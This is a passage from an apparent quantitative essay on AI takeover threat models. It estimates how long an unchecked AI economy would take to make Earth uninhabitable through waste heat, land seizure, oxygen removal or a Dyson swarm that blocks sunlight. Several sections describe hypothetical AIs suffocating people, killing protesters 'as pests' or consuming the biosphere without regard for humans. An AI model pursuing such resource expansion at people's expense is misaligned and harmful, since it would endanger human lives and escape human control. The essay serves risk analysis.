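Removing the oxygen makes sense as a way to stop rust only if the AI has an extraordinary amount of unprotected metal in open air. Suppose the AI protects nothing and simply replaces its steel every 50 years, at 20 megajoules a kilogram. That costs it 0.4 megajoules a year for each kilogram in use. For liquefying the oxygen to save as much energy within a century, the AI would need

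2.4 × 10²⁴ / (0.4 × 10⁶ × 100) = 6 × 10¹⁶ kg

of exposed steel. That is 2,000 times the steel now in use, or a plate 15 millimetres thick over the whole planet, oceans included. For lifting the oxygen into space, the plate would have to be almost half a metre thick. Cheaper protection would raise these amounts further. If coatings cut the cost of corrosion to a tenth, the AI would need ten times as much steel.

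An AI that already collects a large share of the Sun's output would easily have enough energy to remove the Earth's oxygen, but it could use that energy for its goal instead. If it has so much energy that the difference would hardly matter, then a little less rust would hardly matter either. Removing the oxygen would be worthwhile if the AI had a huge number of machines on the Earth's surface that it couldn't coat, enclose, build from other materials or move. But an AI working on the scale of the Sun would have most of its machines in space, so it isn't clear why it would leave so many on the one nearby planet with plenty of oxygen.

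An AI might also remove the oxygen to use it, although rock and water contain far more, or to suffocate people. Suffocating people this way would be an attack, and a very slow one for an AI with about as much industry as humanity has. Preventing corrosion wouldn't justify removing the oxygen for an AI with that much industry, or with more, until metal covers most of the Earth or the AI finds a removal method that takes almost no resources and doesn't corrode its machines.

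## How soon would industrial growth make the Earth uninhabitable?

An AI could make the Earth uninhabitable without removing its oxygen, by running a very large economy. Its machines would give off waste heat and might take over land that now grows food. Nobody has to intend either harm. Both get worse as the economy grows, so how long people would have depends mostly on the growth rate.

### How much heat is too much

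The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and it can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The power it radiates depends on its temperature:

*P* = σ*AT*⁴.

Here *A* is the Earth's surface area, *T* is its temperature in kelvins and σ is a constant of nature. The temperature is proportional to the fourth root of the power, so doubling the power raises the temperature by only 19 percent.

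The Earth radiates into space like a body at 255 K, or −18 °C, and the greenhouse effect keeps the ground about 33 degrees warmer than that. If machines add heat equal to a share *x* of the absorbed sunlight, the planet warms by

255 × ((1 + *x*)^¼ − 1) degrees.

Extra heat of 1 percent warms the Earth by about 0.6 °C, 10 percent by about 6 °C and 100 percent by about 48 °C. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses a slightly different version of this formula that gives about 13 percent more warming for the same heat.

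They consider three dangerous levels of warming. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity. At about 12 °C of warming, large parts of the Earth could become too hot for people and most other mammals. At about 42 °C, so much water vapour might reach the upper atmosphere that the planet would gradually lose its water to space.

By their figures, humanity used about 2 × 10¹³ watts in 2022, roughly twice the 10¹³ watts used in the oxygen estimates. The table shows how long growth from that level would take to cause each amount of warming.

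| Warming | Extra heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use compared with today | Time at 3% growth a year | Time at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 °C | 1% | 60 times | 139 years | 6 years |
| 6 °C | 10% | 600 times | 216 years | 9 years |
| 12 °C | 20% | 1,200 times | 240 years | 10 years |
| 42 °C | 84% | 5,000 times | 288 years | 12 years |
| 48 °C | 100% | 6,000 times | 294 years | 13 years |

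In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Murphy (2022) writes that human energy use has typically grown by 2 or 3 percent a year over the past century. He calculates that growth of 2.3 percent a year would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He uses the calculation to show that such growth has to stop, not to predict that the Earth will get that hot. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) similarly puts the thermodynamic limit to growth less than 400 years away.

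Better efficiency wouldn't delay the limit for long. If machines needed only a tenth as much energy for the same work, the economy could double another 3.3 times before it produced the same heat. Those doublings would take 78 years at 3 percent annual growth, but a little over 3 years if the economy doubled every year.

Present AI is far below this scale. The International Energy Agency estimated that all the world's data centres, most of which do work other than AI, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. That is an average of 47 billion watts, or less than one two-millionth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Data centres would have to double their consumption about 18 times to produce heat equal to 10 percent of that sunlight.

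### Why the warming would probably be worse

The formula leaves out feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Climate scientists' best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. At that rate, 1 percent more heat, or 2.4 watts per square metre, would cause about 1.8 °C of warming, three times the figure in the table. If the same ratio held at higher temperatures, warming would reach 12 °C one or two doublings of the economy sooner.

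Beyond some level of heating, the temperature may not settle until the oceans have evaporated. According to *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012), an atmosphere full of water vapour can radiate only about 300 watts per square metre, however hot the ground gets. The Earth now absorbs about 240, so extra heat of about 25 percent would exceed the limit. In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte and colleagues, 2013), a climate model reaches the runaway state at about 375 watts per square metre of incoming sunlight, only 10 percent more than today's 341. Waste heat isn't the same as extra sunlight, but these results suggest that the simple formula is too optimistic from about the second row of the table onwards.

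The oceans would slow the warming a little because water takes a lot of energy to heat. But even 10 percent extra heat could warm their top 70 metres by 1 °C in about 100 days if none of it escaped. If the economy doubled every year, the oceans would delay dangerous temperatures by perhaps a year.

### What fast growth would need

Nobody has seen a whole economy double in a year. Binder (2026) makes the best recent argument that one could, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do and can therefore operate robots, though he says current systems aren't close to this. The economy could then manufacture robots as its workers and reinvest most of its output, whereas people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

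Binder finds that such an economy could double about once a year with production methods from 2017 and no new technology. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. Growth would start more slowly because robots and the machine tools to build them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If it then doubled every two years, and total energy use grew at the same pace, waste heat would reach the 12 °C level after about 22 years.

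However, getting that far would take an enormous amount of fuel. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last longer, but even a generous estimate of 10,000 billion tonnes of carbon in fossil fuels comes to only about 4 × 10²³ joules. An economy that burned nothing else and doubled its energy use every year would use all of it by about the ninth doubling, just before waste heat reached 10 percent. Carbon dioxide would have caused serious damage well before then.

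Binder expects the economy to double every two years or so without fossil fuels. A commenter under *The Industrial Explosion*, a forum post on the same subject, objects that the post underestimates how long a solar-powered factory would need to copy itself. Today, a solar panel typically takes about a year to generate the energy that went into making it. If the economy spent a third of its energy on new panels, its energy supply would double every ln 2 × 1 ÷ ⅓ ≈ 2.1 years, which is close to Binder's figure.

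Solar power on the ground also heats the planet much less than other sources, because the land would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that it adds at most about 30 percent as much heat as the same power from nuclear reactors or fossil fuels. This is probably still too high, because they assume that the ground under the panels would have reflected as much sunlight as the Earth does on average, and much of the Earth's reflection comes from clouds. Panels would fill all the available space before they produced enough heat to be deadly.

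So the growth in the later rows of the table requires nuclear power or energy from space. Adding 10 percent would take about 4 million nuclear reactors of today's usual size, and the world has around 440. If people still used as much material for each unit of energy as they do now, they would also dig up about 60 trillion tonnes a year, enough to cover all the land on Earth with 15 centimetres of rock. Digging on that scale might kill people before the heat does.

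### Could fusion boil the oceans?

People who discuss AI risk online sometimes claim that an AI could boil the oceans with the waste heat from nuclear fusion. The oceans contain enough fuel to do this. About one in every 6,400 hydrogen atoms in seawater is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is relatively easy to fuse. Fusing all of it would release about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, about 4,000 times the 4 × 10²⁷ joules needed to heat and evaporate all the water.

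Suppose fusion plants gave off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, bringing the Earth's total heat input to 2.4 × 10¹⁷ watts. A steamy planet could radiate at most about 300 watts per square metre, or 1.5 × 10¹⁷ watts in all. The remaining 9 × 10¹⁶ watts would take about 1,400 years to boil the oceans away. With ten times as many plants, it would still take about a century.

The claim is therefore physically possible, though it would take many fusion power stations and nobody has yet built a commercial one. People would be in serious trouble before the oceans boiled, at a fifth of the heat in this example.

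### Land and food

A solar-powered economy would first compete with people for land. Panels that convert 20 percent of sunlight and cover the ground completely would generate about 40 watts per square metre on average. Supplying all the energy people use now would take 500,000 square kilometres, about the size of Spain. If energy use doubled five times, the panels would need 16 million square kilometres, as much land as all the world's crops occupy. After six doublings, they would need more than the 28 million square kilometres of barren land on Earth, and after eight, nearly all the land that isn't under ice.

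An economy that put its panels in deserts first could therefore avoid farmland for more than five doublings. But farmland suits solar panels because it is flat, clear and close to roads and power lines. A hectare of solar farm can generate about 800 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $32,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour. A hectare of American maize yields about 11 tonnes, worth about $2,000. Before counting the cost of the panels, the solar farm brings in about 16 times as much revenue. The main reasons solar farms haven't replaced most farmland are that people need only a limited amount of electricity and that they also need food. A machine economy that doubled every year or two might have no such limit on its demand for electricity.

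In Critch and Tsimerman's story, a robot economy replaces farms with solar panels. A few humans stay rich because they own robots, in places where humans are still allowed to, but most can't pay enough to keep farms running. People also become a minority of voters, so they have little chance of passing laws to protect agriculture. The story is mainly about losing political power, because even a poor population with enough votes could ban building on cropland.

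Critch and Tsimerman classify the deaths in this story as unintentional, but some humans protest violently and the machines kill them "as pests". Those deaths are intentional, even if most of the others aren't. It would be hard to take the world's farmland without fighting some of the people who depend on it.

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, explains how this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its company wanted. Firms grow mainly with the earnings they keep:

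earnings kept = output − wages − payments to owners − wear on machines − taxes.

A firm that pays people less can grow faster, so over time firms that pay people almost nothing would dominate the economy. This could happen without anyone programming an AI to pursue it. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent economy would be so rich that even a tiny share of it would make people wealthy. Pueyo replies that this wouldn't help if most of the growth were in things other than food, such as online services, while the food supply stayed limited and machines bid up the price of the resources needed to produce it. A small share of the income would then buy only a small share of the food.

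Pueyo assumes that firms face almost no political limits. But governments could tax firms to redirect some of their earnings to people, and could reserve land for crops. The argument is therefore strongest where people have already lost control of the government, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

### Why one failure is enough

In their Human Fragility Argument, Critch and Krueger compare an Earth transformed by an unstoppable AI to a randomly chosen planet. They conclude that such an AI would probably make the Earth deadly to people unless somebody tried to prevent it. If people need ten conditions to hold and each independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

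The conditions aren't really independent, because the growth of one economy affects most of them. They would also fail at very different times. Machines could occupy the farmland after a few doublings and cause deadly heat after about ten, while the oxygen would last for millions of years. This makes the problem more manageable than the general argument suggests, because anyone who wanted to keep people alive would know which conditions to monitor, and limiting the economy's size would protect several of them at once.

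Critch and Krueger don't claim to know how much effort would be enough. They mention the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that complicated and tightly connected systems will sometimes fail catastrophically. They also mention research on organisations that have run dangerous systems safely for decades. But an AI that nobody could stop would have to operate safely indefinitely, whereas a human organisation only has to do so for as long as people need it.

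### Harm without a plan

A more ambitious argument, known as substrate-needs convergence, says that even an AI that wanted to protect people would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Its proponents reason as follows:

1. Hardware wears out, so an AI that lasts has to keep making replacements.
2. The parts and software vary, and each variant affects its surroundings in countless small ways.
3. Variants whose effects help to maintain or reproduce them become more common, whether or not the AI wants this.
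4. The effects that accumulate therefore suit machines, which need very different conditions from people.
5. The AI can't detect and correct all of these effects, and those it misses are the ones that spread.

The proponents expect industrial growth to kill everyone in less than 500 years. Their argument differs from instrumental convergence because the harmful changes don't have to serve any of the AI's goals.

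Critics answer that deliberate engineering works much faster than natural selection. An AI could keep many copies of its software, compare them regularly and shut down any that had changed. It could also put most of its industry on other planets. Proponents reply that comparing copies catches simple errors in code but not the complicated effects that industry has on its surroundings.

The proponents are right that no control system catches everything, but the errors it misses don't necessarily add up to something deadly. Selection also requires differences to carry over from one generation to the next, and a factory makes parts from a design, so a slightly unusual part doesn't normally produce more parts like itself. An AI doesn't need to track every subtle effect to notice that the air is getting hotter or that harvests are failing. A persistent poison at very low concentrations would be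 a better example for the proponents, because it could spread widely before anyone noticed.

Selection among competing companies is more plausible, because successful companies do expand and others copy them. Suppose that 1 percent of industry uses a dirty method and doubles every year, while the rest uses a clean method and doubles every two years. The dirty part would grow to half of all industry in about 13 years. If the dirty method were only a little better, allowing growth of 100 percent a year instead of 90 percent, this would take 90 years. Even the clean factories would overheat the planet long before then, so small advantages would matter less than growth itself. A single AI that owned everything could ban the dirty method, but competing AIs could do so only by agreement.

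### Would the heat drive industry into space?

An AI would have reasons not to let the Earth get too hot, because cooling equipment would have to work harder and growth would eventually stop. But machines could cope with temperatures that would kill most people. Data centres already operate in Singapore, which is about 12 °C warmer than the Earth's average. If the whole planet warmed by that much, machines in most places would be running in a climate like Singapore's today, while Singapore would average about 40 °C.

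Waste heat is unlikely to force an AI off the planet in time to save people. The economy would double only about 2.3 times between 12 °C of warming and the point where its heat equalled all the absorbed sunlight. If it doubled every year, even an AI that left before that point might leave too late. Pueyo points out, as do Balbi and Lingam, that collecting solar power in space and sending it to Earth wouldn't solve the problem, because the energy would still end up as heat here. To avoid this, the machines that use the power would have to be in space too.

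An AI that planned ahead might leave much sooner. Suppose it sends a small fraction of its industry into space when waste heat reaches 1 percent, instead of waiting for 100 percent. It then starts with a hundredth as much equipment, but 6.6 doublings of Earth's industry earlier. If industry can double as fast in space as on Earth, that equipment will have grown a hundredfold by the later launch date, so the AI loses nothing by going early. If industry doubles only half as fast in space, the equipment will have grown tenfold, and the AI has a reason to build more on Earth first.

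Even after industry starts in space, it could keep growing on Earth. A single AI would suffer all the damage from its own heat, so it might limit its factories here once they began to interfere with each other. If thousands of competing AIs shared the planet, each would gain the full output of a new factory but suffer only a tiny part of the extra heat. They might keep building until the planet was too hot for people, even if they would all have preferred to leave earlier.

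## Can planets be taken apart, and what would that do to the Earth?

Industry in space is not bound by the Earth's limit on waste heat, but it still needs energy and materials. The Sun supplies nearly all the energy in the solar system, and collecting a large share of it would take more material than anyone could reasonably launch from the Earth's surface. The usual examples therefore involve taking planets apart.

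### How much energy the Sun offers

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and will last for about another five billion years. Less than one part in two billion of its output reaches the Earth. The Earth's own fuels could match that total output only briefly. All its fossil fuels, even by a generous estimate, contain as much energy as the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. The deuterium in the oceans would match about 12 hours of the Sun's output, and the uranium and thorium in the continental crust would add less than half a day. If an AI could fuse ordinary hydrogen, as the Sun does, seawater would supply about eight years' worth, but that reaction is so slow that nobody knows how to build a reactor for it.

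Space also has far more room for shedding heat. A sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance has around 600 million times the Earth's surface area, according to Anders Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ*. If collectors completely enclose the Sun and use all its energy, they have to radiate all of it away again from the outside of the swarm. Their temperature is then

*T* = 394 / √*R* kelvins,

where *R* is their distance from the Sun, measured in Earth distances. That gives about 360 °C at Mercury's distance, 120 °C at the Earth's and 5 °C at twice the Earth's. (In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a sphere at the Earth's distance is said to be enough to radiate all the Sun's power at 255 K, or −18 °C. By this formula, the sphere would have to be 2.4 times as wide.)

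### Dyson's swarm

In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson described such a structure in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* to help astronomers find aliens. He argued that matter and energy ultimately limit the growth of any industrial species, and that the largest accessible supplies in a solar system like ours would be Jupiter's mass and the Sun's light. An economy growing 1 percent a year would be a trillion times larger in only about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Spread around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, the material would be 2 to 3 metres thick.

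Dyson expected the result to look like a dark object that radiated as much power as the star inside it, but in infrared. He didn't predict that people would build one, writing, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system."

Dyson meant a loose swarm of objects, each in its own orbit. Many people think that he proposed a solid shell, partly because he wrote of "a spherical shell revolving around the sun". Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, recounts that Dyson answered letters about the paper later the same year by calling a solid shell or ring "mechanically impossible".

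Nothing would keep a solid shell centred on the Sun. Inside a uniform hollow sphere, the gravitational pulls from all sides cancel out, so the shell and the Sun exert no net gravitational force on each other. Wright shows that the pressure of sunlight wouldn't keep the shell centred either. Any small push would start it drifting, and without engines to correct its course it would eventually hit the Sun. It would also buckle under its own weight. A swarm avoids both problems because each collector orbits the Sun separately, as a planet does.

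### Mercury in 31 years

The best-known construction plan is in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They started from the question of why we see no aliens, and wanted to show that even humanity could send small self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. With the right launchers and probes that carry a 30-gram payload, this would take at most the energy the Sun puts out in six hours. Their plan needs a Dyson swarm to collect that much energy.

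"Eternity in Six Hours" proposes Mercury as the source of material because it is close to the Sun and made mostly of metal. If half of its mass were made into mirrors surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance, the mirrors would weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They could be much thinner, with struts to hold them in shape. They would concentrate sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells.

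Armstrong and Sandberg make five main assumptions:

1. The collectors deliver a third of the solar energy they catch to Mercury as useful power.
2. The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
3. A tenth of the power throws material into space, perhaps with electromagnetic launchers, and the rest goes into refining it or is lost.
4. Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
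5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

The first square kilometre of collectors supplies about 3 billion watts, as much as three large nuclear reactors. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 megajoules, so a tenth of the collectors' power lifts 33 kilograms a second, or about a million tonnes a year. Half of this material becomes 135 square kilometres of new collectors. At that rate, a collector supplies the energy to lift the material for another of the same size in less than three days. The new collector starts working five years later.

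New collectors lift material for more collectors, so growth soon becomes exponential. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. For most of the project, Mercury would look almost unchanged through a telescope.

A simplified calculation with the same five assumptions gives about 35 years. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects that figure.

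| Change | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 35 years |
| Building collectors takes 1 year | 10 years |
| The first array covers 1 square metre | 49 years |
| A hundredth of the power goes into lifting | 59 years |
| Building collectors takes 10 years | 62 years |

Starting with an array a million times smaller adds only 14 years, because 20 doublings make up the difference. The time it takes to build each new round of collectors matters much more. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a 1980 design for a space probe that takes 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel so slowly. If each round of collectors took that long, the project would last about 1,700 years.

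Unlike removing the oxygen, this project would recover the energy it used almost as soon as it was finished. It would take about 1.8 × 10³¹ joules, including the refining, and a finished swarm that delivered a third of the Sun's output would supply that in less than two days. The energy needed is therefore no obstacle for an AI that can use so much. An AI that needed only a millionth of the Sun's output could build a far smaller swarm from asteroids.

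### Bottlenecks other than energy

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method "exploratory engineering". They work out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build, but this doesn't tell us when anyone will build it. Their most important assumption is that machines can do every task, including building more machines. The calculation then lets the number of mines, launchers and factories grow as fast as the energy supply. In the final four years of the project, these would have to handle about 800 million times as much material a year as people now extract from the Earth.

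Growing from one square kilometre to a full sphere takes about 55 doublings, each lasting about eight and a half months in the simplified calculation. If the factories on Mercury doubled only every two years, about as fast as Binder's automated economy without fossil fuels, they would need about 110 years. That is still quick for dismantling a planet, but other agents would have much longer to interfere, and an AI that discounts the future heavily might not consider the project worthwhile.

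Heat is another problem. If the launchers wasted only a tenth as much energy as they put into the cargo, and Mercury's surface had to radiate this heat away over the last four years, the surface would reach about 4,000 °C, well above the boiling point of iron. The launched material could carry the heat away instead, warming by several hundred degrees, but the refining uses nine times as much energy as the lifting and would have to take place far from the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the related problem of cooling the core while digging it up.

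The finished collectors also get in each other's way. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) considers a swarm that avoids collisions but makes no attempt to avoid shadows. Its share of the starlight is

1 − e^(−τ),

where τ is the total area of the collectors divided by the area of the sphere they orbit on. Armstrong and Sandberg's design has τ = 1, so in random orbits it would catch only 63 percent of the light. Catching 95 percent would take three times as much collector area, and 99 percent would take 4.6 times as much. Thinner mirrors could provide the extra area without any more material.

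Collisions are more serious because objects at Mercury's distance orbit at about 48 kilometres a second. *Ground to Dust* (2025) distinguishes the time before an average collector hits something from the time a whole swarm takes to grind itself to fragments. The swarm can be destroyed in much less time, because debris from each early collision can destroy other collectors. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that a full swarm left unguided in random orbits "would immediately self-destruct". Armstrong and Sandberg had already argued that orderly orbits exist and that collectors have plenty of energy to correct their course. This seems right for a working swarm, but the AI would have to keep steering it for as long as it wanted the energy.

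People have also proposed much smaller swarms. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* describes a factory on Mars that would launch over 5.5 billion satellites into orbit around that planet. Within fifty years, they would generate 18.35 trillion watts, as much power as humanity used in 2019. That is about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output, and the swarm would not noticeably change the sunlight reaching the Earth.

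### Larger planets and the Sun

The gravitational binding energy of a body is the least energy needed to pull it apart against its own gravity. For a uniform ball of mass *M* and radius *r*, with *G* as the gravitational constant, it is

3*GM*² / 5*r*.

Planets are denser towards the centre, which makes the true figure somewhat higher.

| Body | Binding energy | Equivalent solar output |
|---|---|---|
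| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 80 minutes |
| Earth | 2.5 × 10³² J | About a week |
| Jupiter | At least 2 × 10³⁶ J | At least 170 years |

These times hold only if all the Sun's power goes into lifting. If only a thirtieth does, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, collecting enough energy to take the Earth apart would take about seven and a half months. An AI with a finished swarm could therefore supply the energy, but removing the heat would probably take much longer.

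However, an AI would need a reason other than solar energy to take the Earth apart. Mercury alone contains enough material to surround the Sun, and Armstrong and Sandberg put their swarm at less than 0.1 percent of the mass of the planets. Once the swarm catches nearly all the Sun's light, taking the Earth apart would provide more matter but no more solar energy, and the matter is useful only if the AI's goal still rewards having more of it. Similar material is also easier to lift from elsewhere. Lifting a kilogram from the Earth takes seven times as much energy as lifting it from Mercury, and asteroids have almost no gravity to overcome.

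The Sun contains more than 99 percent of the solar system's mass, so an AI that wanted matter above all might eventually turn to it. *On Eating the Sun*, a forum post, argues that advanced AI will probably use at least half of the Sun for computers, other equipment and fuel within 10,000 years. It argues that a machine's mass ultimately limits how much computing it can do, and that whoever has the most computers will develop technology fastest. On this view, a single AI in charge would want to develop technology quickly, and competing AIs would have to do so to keep up with each other.

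The post gives no estimate of the energy required. Lifting a kilogram off the Sun takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, 3,000 times as much as lifting it off the Earth. Lifting half of the Sun would take 1.9 × 10⁴¹ joules, as much energy as the Sun gives off in 16 million years. The sunlight from 10,000 years could lift only about 0.03 percent of the Sun's mass, though that is still 100 times the mass of the Earth.

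The AI could get the rest of the energy by fusing some of the hydrogen it lifted. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift about 3,300 kilograms, so the AI wouldn't run out of fuel. But to finish within 10,000 years, its reactors would have to produce 1,600 times as much power as the Sun. If a tenth of that power escaped as heat in all directions, the Earth would warm to more than 600 °C. The project is therefore possible in principle, but the 10,000-year estimate depends on fusion technology far more advanced than a Dyson swarm. It also depends on more computing remaining useful enough to justify the effort, which it wouldn't for many goals.

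### A warm, dark Earth

An AI could endanger people without dismantling the Earth. From Earth, a finished swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would look like a dark disc about 46 degrees wide, nearly 90 times as wide as the Sun looks now.

It is easy to assume that the Earth would then freeze, but the Sun would still produce the same power inside the swarm, and that energy has to go somewhere. Once the temperature of the collectors stops rising,

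power radiated by the swarm = power from the Sun − power stored or sent away.

Machines that compute or manufacture turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. Even lifting all of Mercury into space would store only as much energy as the Sun emits in 80 minutes. If the AI uses its energy within the swarm and the swarm radiates equally in every direction, about as much power reaches the Earth as before. It arrives as infrared radiation because the collectors, at about 360 °C, aren't hot enough to glow visibly.

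The effect on the Earth's temperature is harder to calculate, because the planet absorbs infrared and sunlight differently. It reflects about 30 percent of sunlight but would reflect much less infrared, partly because snow and ice are bright in visible light but almost black at these wavelengths. If it absorbed all the incoming power, its radiating temperature would rise from −18 °C to about 6 °C. But the greenhouse effect would be weaker. It works because sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which then loses heat slowly, whereas water vapour and carbon dioxide would absorb much of the swarm's infrared high in the atmosphere.

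These two effects let us set rough limits. If the Earth still reflected 30 percent of the incoming power and had no greenhouse effect, its surface would average −18 °C. If it absorbed everything and kept its present greenhouse effect, the surface would average about 39 °C. Today's average is about 15 °C. Narrowing this range would take a climate model, but energy conservation is enough to rule out the Earth freezing simply because the swarm blocks the Sun.

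The Earth could freeze if the AI used the Sun's energy in ways that carried it out of the solar system, such as sending beams of light or launching fast probes. If a third of the Sun's output left, the Earth would be about 25 degrees colder than if all of it stayed. If 90 percent left, which is close to the physical maximum for converting sunlight to useful work, the Earth's radiating temperature would fall by more than 100 degrees.

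Photosynthesis would stop at any of these temperatures. Plants use light of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres, because photons of longer wavelengths don't carry enough energy to drive the chemistry. A surface at 360 °C radiates most strongly at about 4.6 micrometres, and the visible light from it would be only about a ten-billionth of what reaches the Earth today.

Unless people could grow food under lamps, they would starve long before the oxygen ran low. The loss of daylight would be a side effect, since the AI would have the same reason to build the swarm even if nothing lived on the Earth.

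The loss of light would also be sudden. In the simplified calculation, the swarm goes from blocking 1 percent of sunlight to nearly all of it in less than five years. But the Earth would go fully dark only if the collectors covered nearly the whole sphere around the Sun. If they had as much area as the sphere but followed random orbits, about 37 percent of the sunlight would still get through on average. Many plants could survive that, though harvests would suffer. An AI could also leave a gap for light to reach the Earth, but it would need a reason to.

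### Collectors beyond the Earth

A swarm outside the Earth's orbit has the opposite effect. The Earth still gets its ordinary sunlight, so plants would have light. But it also gets infrared from collectors all around it, which could make the planet too hot for plants.

*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) examines this for a swarm of solar panels. Peters told pv magazine that he was surprised to find nothing on the idea in the scientific literature, and that all the relevant questions can be resolved using conservation of energy. Panels close to the Sun get too hot to work well. At the Earth's distance they would reach about 400 K, which matches the formula above, and could convert at most 25 percent of the light into electricity.

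Larger spheres are cooler but need more material. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete sphere beyond the Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 degrees. The amount of warming depends on the sphere's size and surface. A perfectly black sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would add about 300 watts per square metre to the 240 the Earth now absorbs, raising its radiating temperature by about 57 degrees before any feedbacks. Panels that reflected some of the light back inwards would cause more warming, because all the Sun's power would still have to escape through the sphere.

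Peters suggests a partial swarm at that distance instead. It would cover 22 percent of the sphere, convert 4 percent of the Sun's power to electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees. The panels would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40 percent of Mercury's mass and probably more silicon than Mercury contains.

pv magazine also reports his conclusion that a sphere beyond the Earth's orbit wouldn't endanger life here, which seems to contradict the 140 degrees. His abstract is more careful. Life could persist inside such a sphere, but people would need some way to control the planet's temperature. An AI that didn't care about the Earth would have no reason to provide one.

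An AI that wants as much energy as possible for its material would do better to build close to the Sun. Capturing the same share of sunlight takes 30 times as much collector area at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun as at Mercury's distance. Collectors near Mercury's orbit would run hotter, but Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors and heat engines could tolerate more heat than ordinary solar panels. So darkness is probably a more likely danger to the Earth than this kind of overheating.

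### People want the Sun's energy too

Companies have already announced plans to move computing into orbit. In November 2025, Google introduced Project Suncatcher, which researches solar-powered satellites that would carry Google's AI chips and communicate by laser. Google said a solar panel in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on Earth, and planned to launch two prototype satellites with the company Planet by early 2027.

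SpaceX has more ambitious plans. In January 2026, it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. It described them as a first step towards becoming a "Kardashev II-level civilization". On the scale that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, a Type II civilization can use the entire energy output of its star.

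A million satellites using 100 kilowatts each would together use less than a trillionth of a percent of the Sun's output. When SpaceX acquired the AI company xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk, who led both companies, wrote that factories on the Moon could eventually launch 500 to 1,000 trillion watts' worth of AI satellites a year and so capture a significant share of the Sun's power. At a constant 1,000 trillion watts a year, reaching 1 percent of the Sun's output would take almost 4 billion years. If the total doubled every year after the first, it would take about 32 years. As with Mercury, the time needed depends mostly on whether the factories can build more factories.

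People as well as a misaligned AI could want a Dyson swarm. Google and SpaceX want energy in space for commercial reasons, and Armstrong and Sandberg list several motives that could lead people to expand much further, including fear that others will do it first. This is some evidence for instrumental convergence, since agents with different goals can all use the Sun's energy. But the people making these plans live on the Earth and need its harvests, so they have a strong reason to stop before they block the daylight, or to build so that it still reaches the Earth, while an AI would have such a reason only if it followed from its goals.

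## What would it cost to spare the Earth?

An AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would have over two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Such an AI would seem to give up almost nothing by letting the Earth keep its sunlight, so some people expect that it would do so.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* that the small amount of sunlight needed to spare the Earth is not a reason to expect a superintelligence to spare it. He puts the Earth's share of the Sun's light at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Even if he gave money away at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after 2.2 billion gifts, long before he had covered every possible way to spend $77.

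Soares makes a similar point about burning the biosphere for energy in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Burning everything alive would yield only as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 50 microseconds. But an indifferent AI could use both sources, so it would burn the biosphere too, provided that this yielded more energy than the harvesting used.

This seems right for an AI that has no reason to spare the Earth. But an AI might have a very weak reason, and then a lot depends on exactly how much it would have to give up by sparing the Earth.

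### How large a gap does the Earth need?

Yudkowsky's figure is the energy that actually reaches the Earth. With the Earth's radius and its distance from the Sun in kilometres, the share is

6,370² / (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

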